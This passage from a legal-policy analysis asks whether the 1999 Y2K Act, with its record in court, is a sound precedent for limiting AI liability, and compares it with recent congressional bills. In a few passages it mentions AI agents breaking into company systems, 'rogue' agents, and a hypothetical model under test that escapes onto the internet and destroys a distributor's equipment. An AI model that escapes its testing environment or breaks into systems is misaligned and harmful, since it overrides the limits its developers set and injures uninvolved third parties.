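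GAO's list allows a rough check on Miller's claim. GAO looked for cases that raised any year-2000 issue, so its list could include suits that the Act did not restrict, such as those over physical injury or, on the New York judge's reading, insurance. If the Act had been preventing many suits, these unrestricted kinds should have continued after January 1, 2000, but GAO found only one case of any kind. That suggests there was little to sue over, although GAO stopped looking in August 2000 and plaintiffs often have several years to file.

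### The law that already applied

Courts were also rejecting Y2K claims without relying on the Act. *Battling over the Bug* (Sang 2000), a survey by a London solicitor, found that the plaintiff had lost every American case that a court had decided. Plaintiffs had won something only by settling, as Produce Palace did. The survey found no decided cases in England, Canada or Australia, where the Act did not apply. This is weak evidence, since the survey came out on January 1, 2000.

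Many plaintiffs lost because they sued before anything failed. The New York suits against Intuit, including *Faegenburg v. Intuit*, ended this way in December 1998. In *Yu v. IBM*, a doctor sued over medical software even though the defendants had already installed a working fix for free.

Other plaintiffs lost because of the terms of their contracts. Ruth Kaczmarek, a software developer, sued Microsoft because its FoxPro database program treated two-digit years as twentieth-century dates by default. Judge Castillo (1999) dismissed the case, *Kaczmarek v. Microsoft Corp*. The manual explained the default and how to switch to four-digit years, and the contract incorporated the manual. According to Microsoft (1999), the court saw "nothing inherently wrong" with the default, particularly since the company had disclosed it. In *Paragon v. Macola*, an Ohio court held that the license was the complete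 agreement between the parties. The license contained no promise about 2000, and the court would not imply one.

Other claims failed because of time limits. In *Against Gravity v. Quarterdeck*, the software's 90-day warranty had run out about two years before the defect would appear. A Michigan hotel owner whose reservation system could not record bookings for 2000 had missed the deadline for suing, which was four years after the seller delivered the system.

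Sang expected plaintiffs to do better after January 1, 2000, because they could then prove damage, which is a reasonable objection to relying on the early cases. But proof of damage would not have removed the contract terms or the deadlines, as a ruling from February 2000 shows. Peerless, a small retailer in Pittsburgh, had bought cash register software from Synchronics, a company with about fifty employees. Peerless sued in June 1998, so the Act did not apply. Judge Smith (2000), in *Peerless Wall and Window Coverings v. Synchronics, Inc*, accepted that replacing the software would cost Peerless money and rejected Synchronics' argument that there were no damages, but Peerless still lost. The license sold the software "as is," with a 90-day warranty covering only the disks and the manual, and one of the owners had signed a form agreeing to it. The existing rule against recovering economic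 loss in tort blocked the claim for negligent misrepresentation.

The fraud claim came closer to succeeding. The manual used October 9, 2005, as a sample date, and Smith concluded that this gave Synchronics a duty to warn that the software could not process such dates properly. The claim failed because the owners had not seen the manual before buying. A customer who had read it first would have had a better case, so existing law did not make every Y2K suit hopeless. The threat of a suit also had some value, since companies like RealWorld settled.

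The Act may have discouraged some Y2K suits, especially small ones in which the extra steps it required cost more than the claim was worth. But there were few serious failures, and courts were already enforcing license terms strictly, so the Act probably did not prevent a large number of suits.

### Did it speed up or slow down repairs?

When Clinton signed the Act, 165 days before January 1, 2000, most decisions about repairs had already been made. Thomas says that most companies had set a target of December 1998, and auditors had been pressing their clients since 1997 to show that their important systems would work. Nunno noted that in late March 1999 the Federal Communications Commission was already "guardedly optimistic" about telephone service, and the American Hospital Association reported that most hospitals expected to be ready in time.

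The Act could still have affected companies that started late, and software makers deciding whether to give customers a free fix. *Peerless* offers a little evidence about the software makers. Synchronics refused to provide a free upgrade, Peerless sued, and Synchronics then developed a free patch. This fits the opponents' argument that lawsuits led to repairs, but Synchronics may have had other reasons, and the events began a year before the Act.

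There seem to be no figures comparing the pace of repairs before and after July 1999. Any such figures would be hard to interpret, because repairs were becoming much cheaper anyway. In 1996 experts put the cost at $1 to $2 per line of code and expected it to pass $4 by 1998. Instead, Thomas says, automated tools gradually brought it down to a few cents, which let many late starters catch up.

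## Does the Act support limits on liability for AI?

The Y2K Act has no legal force in a dispute about AI. It covers only date failures before 2003, and no Congress can bind a later one. Lawmakers can use it as a precedent only by copying its wording or by arguing that Congress has done something similar before. Congress itself copied the Act's rule on bankrupt defendants almost word for word from the 1995 securities law. Gore's office had worried more about the Act being used as an argument.

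### Influence on later law

Few if any writers on AI liability seem to cite the Act. The usual comparison is with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law under which websites are generally not liable for what their users post. Mulvin mentions Section 230 and the Y2K Act as limits on technology companies' responsibility, but does not suggest that either law led to the other. *AI and Liability* (Schneier 2026) treats a recent German ruling that held Google liable for its AI search summaries as part of the same long dispute over internet publishing. Cases like this depend on whether the words are the company's own. The court rejected the defense that users could check the answers themselves.

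That question matters much less when an AI agent breaks into a company's computers. The Y2K Act is a closer comparison in that case because it dealt with malfunctioning systems that cost businesses money. It also gave defendants weaker protection than Section 230, which can end a case outright, even one about physical injury, and has no expiration date. The Y2K Act mostly changed procedure and the amount a plaintiff could collect, and only for a few years.

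The Act's most likely descendant is the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005, which moved many class actions from state to federal courts. Wallace (2005), in *Class Actions and Legislative Proposals in the 109th Congress*, explains that it gave federal courts power over class actions worth more than $5 million if any plaintiff lived in a different state from any defendant. An earlier version, H.R. 1875, most clearly resembles the Y2K Act. The House Judiciary Committee described that bill in *Interstate Class Action Jurisdiction Act of 1999* (1999), published two months after Clinton signed the Y2K Act. H.R. 1875 and the Y2K Act both exempt classes with fewer than 100 members and cases that mainly involve one state's citizens and law, and their exceptions for suits against state governments are almost identical. Both also let a defendant move a case to federal court again if the plaintiffs refile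 it.

This does not show that the 2005 law came from the Y2K Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Class Actions and Legislative Proposals in the 108th Congress* (2004), attempts at such a law began in the Congress of 1997–98, and the 2003 bills were the fourth. The House Judiciary Committee argued for H.R. 1875 on the grounds that a person with a $75,001 claim over a fall could go to federal court, but 25 million product owners with claims worth $15 billion usually could not. That argument had nothing to do with computers. The Y2K Act was probably an early use of an idea that business groups already wanted for class actions in general.

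### The AI bills

Members of Congress have proposed both limits on AI liability and new rights to sue. None of these proposals appears to have become law.

Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, introduced the RISE Act in the U.S. Senate as *S. 2081* (2025). It would create a safe harbor, which would protect AI developers from lawsuits only if they met stated conditions. The protection would cover errors an AI product made while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish technical documents about the product, tell professionals about its known failures, and update this information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

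If an AI tool misread a scan and the patient died, the RISE Act would still let the family sue the doctor, but not a developer that had met the Act's conditions. The Y2K Act would not have limited either claim. But most of the Y2K Act's protections applied whether or not a company had warned anyone. In that respect, the RISE Act is closer to the Kerry–Robb amendment of 1999, which also made protection depend on warning customers.

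Another bill in the U.S. Senate, the *AI LEAD Act*, would do nearly the opposite of the Y2K Act. Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on September 29 as *S. 2937* (2025). It would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI products. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable care in designing a product or warning about it. If the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, the developer would be liable even if it had taken all possible care.

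| | Y2K Act | RISE Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| New right to sue | No | No | Yes, in federal court |
| Physical injury | Outside the Act | Developer immune if it meets the conditions | Developer can be liable |
| Purely financial loss | Mostly barred in tort | Developer immune if it meets the conditions | Developer can be liable |
| Contract terms that limit liability | Courts enforce them strictly | No rule | Unenforceable if they waive rights or limit liability unreasonably |
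| Insolvent developer | Other defendants cover some of its share | No rule | The company using the product can be liable in its place |
| State law that survives | Rules that protect defendants more | Claims outside the immunity, such as fraud | Rules that protect victims more |
| Sunset | Failures before 2003 | None | None |

Two other proposals are temporary, like the Y2K Act, though their drafters may not have had it in mind. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft bill by the policy analyst Dean Ball, would create a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of AI regulations. It would rely on the common law, the judge-made rules that include most of tort. Ball has separately proposed a safe harbor for developers that obtain certification.

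The Great American AI Act also has a three-year limit, but only on its preemption of state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a draft on June 4, 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* explains that the draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Ordinary negligence law does not target AI, so this wording would probably not preempt most tort claims. The draft is therefore closer to a precedent for temporary preemption than to one for limits on liability.

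In October Trahan released a second draft, the CLAIM Act, which would expand liability by making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm caused by the developers' agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Trahan's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, calls it a discussion draft. A week earlier, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would combine a duty of care for AI companies with preemption of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

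The White House's position is less clear. The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework that would not hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks want to hold developers financially responsible for safety. They argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

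### Two present disputes under the Y2K rules

In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, the plaintiff alleged that a chatbot had contributed to a minor's suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that the court allowed a product liability claim to proceed because the app could count as a product and the claim concerned its design, not the ideas it expressed. If Congress had copied the Y2K Act for AI, the law would not have affected this case, because the Act excludes wrongful death claims. It also would not have limited a state attorney general's suit to enforce a consumer protection law, because the Act generally exempts government enforcement.

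A chatbot user who had a breakdown but no physical injury would be worse off, because the claim would come under the Act and the user might recover very little in tort. Congress defined economic loss in section 12 as money awarded to compensate an injured party "for any loss," with examples such as lost profits. Taken literally, that definition could include compensation for emotional distress. A court might well have rejected that reading, but anyone copying the section for AI would need to rewrite it.

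The rules would also hurt a company whose systems an AI model broke into. On October 9, 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm. Eastland notes that few precedents exist for deciding who pays for what a rogue agent does, or how careful a developer has to be.

Suppose a developer is testing a model that gets onto the internet and enters the systems of a parts distributor that has no contract with the developer. The distributor loses $900,000 in sales while its systems are down, pays investigators $300,000 and has to replace $100,000 of equipment that the model's commands physically ruined. Under the Y2K rules, it could recover the $100,000 in tort if state law allowed, plus any lost sales it could trace directly to the ruined equipment. It probably could not recover the rest of its $1.3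 million in losses.

The distributor could avoid this result by proving an intentional tort, but the developer did not intend the break-in, so a court would have to decide whether the model's own pursuit of a goal could count as the developer's intent. Many states already have a similar rule against recovering purely financial loss, so the distributor might fail to recover its losses even without a new law. Copying section 12 would mainly remove the distributor's chance of finding a state court willing to make an exception.

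The distributor may be unable to sue under the AI LEAD Act, even though that Act counts financial injury as harm and does not require a contract. The section on who may sue lists attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, but not companies. The omission may be a drafting mistake, because the heading of the section on developers refers to harm to a "business or consumer."

The Y2K rule on shared fault would matter more for AI than it did in 1999. Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to destroy $1 million of a factory's machinery, and a jury assigns 80 percent of the fault to the criminal and 20 percent to the developer. If the factory cannot identify the criminal and sues only the developer, it collects $200,000. The provision on uncollectible shares does not help the factory, because it covers only defendants in the case. In a typical Y2K dispute, the companies at fault were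 suppliers that the plaintiff could name.

The cap on punitive damages would not protect the largest AI developers, which have far more than 50 employees. But a company's eligibility depends on its number of full-time employees, not its revenue or market value, so an AI company with 40 employees would qualify even if it were worth billions.

### The case for following the Act

In 1999 both parties faced a deadline that nobody could move, and Congress passed the Act within about six months of the first serious drafts. A supporter of limits for AI could point to that speed, but AI has no equivalent deadline, and Congress has not acted as quickly on it. House Democrats rejected the Great American AI Act within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

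The Act also shows that Congress can write a narrow, temporary limit on liability. It excluded physical injury and covered only date failures. Congress had a good reason to choose 2003 as the end date, because nearly every date failure was likely to appear within three years after January 1, 2000. Choosing three years for AI would be closer to a guess, though an expiration date would at least force Congress to look at the law again.

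Keeping an AI law narrow would also be difficult. Under the Y2K Act, a court could tell whether a program had misread a date, but the AI LEAD Act's definition of an AI system could cover much ordinary software, because it includes software that facilitates recommendations or decisions using "algorithmic or computational methods." That breadth might be acceptable in a law that helps victims sue, but in a law modeled on the Y2K Act it would limit claims that had little to do with AI.

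Notice and repair periods are probably the most useful part to copy. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can often fix the model for every customer at once, which is much easier than repairing thousands of separate systems was in 1999. The Y2K Act's waiting period suited Y2K cases because most plaintiffs wanted a repair before anything failed. A customer with a faulty AI product may want the same thing. But for the distributor in the example, a wait of up to 90 days would only delay the case, because fixing the model would not bring back its lost sales.

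Supporters of federal preemption also want one national rule, as Hatch did in 1999. The Y2K Act did not fully provide one, since it let states keep stricter limits on liability. The March 2026 draft of the Trump America AI Act would not fully provide one either. It overrides some state AI rules but lets states give people more protection, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. A company operating nationally would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

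The Act could also fill a gap in the debate over software liability. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, observes that supporters of software liability have focused mostly on which conduct should make a developer liable or qualify it for a safe harbor, and asks what happens after a court finds a developer liable. The Y2K Act mostly left the definition of fault to the states and dealt with how to divide damages, what to do when one defendant is bankrupt, and which losses plaintiffs can recover. Lawmakers who want more liability for AI will also have to answer these questions, even if they answer them differently.

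### The case against

Y2K was one known defect with a fixed date and, for most systems, a known repair. Congress justified the Act by the need to concentrate on that repair "in the time remaining before January 1, 2000." AI developers have no single defect to repair, their products change every few months, and some of the ways a model can fail become known only after its release. A supporter could reply that the RISE Act addresses this by requiring developers to disclose new failures within 30 days. Disclosure would help professionals avoid failures the developer has already discovered, but the immunity would also apply to a claim by the first person harmed by a failure nobody had found.

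The Y2K Act's limits on liability could affect only how hard companies worked to repair their faulty programs, because they had already written and sold them by 1999. But AI developers are still deciding how much to test their next models and whether to release them, and a limit on liability could change those decisions.

Supporters of the new bills rely on this argument. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, a release from Senator Hawley's office, Durbin argued that letting victims sue would force companies to develop products "with safety in mind." The senators behind the hacking bill argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

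Supporters of limits reply that fear of lawsuits can also discourage useful work. Congress found in 1999 that this fear was keeping skilled people away from Y2K repair projects. Similarly, according to the findings in the RISE Act, unclear liability is holding back the responsible use of AI in the professions. Neither set of findings cites a study. The Y2K Act cannot settle the question either, because there is little evidence that it changed how companies behaved.

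Many Y2K plaintiffs had bought the product from the defendant or a dealer, so they could in principle have negotiated a better warranty, or at least chosen another supplier. A company that an AI agent breaks into may never have dealt with the developer, so it would have had no chance to do either. Strict enforcement of contracts and a bar on recovering financial losses in tort are easier to defend between a buyer and a seller than between strangers.

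Companies in 1999 also faced pressure from auditors and regulators, not just from lawsuits. If the federal government now relies on liability instead of new AI safety rules, as Bessent and Sacks recommend, a law like the Y2K Act would weaken one of the main pressures on developers to be careful.
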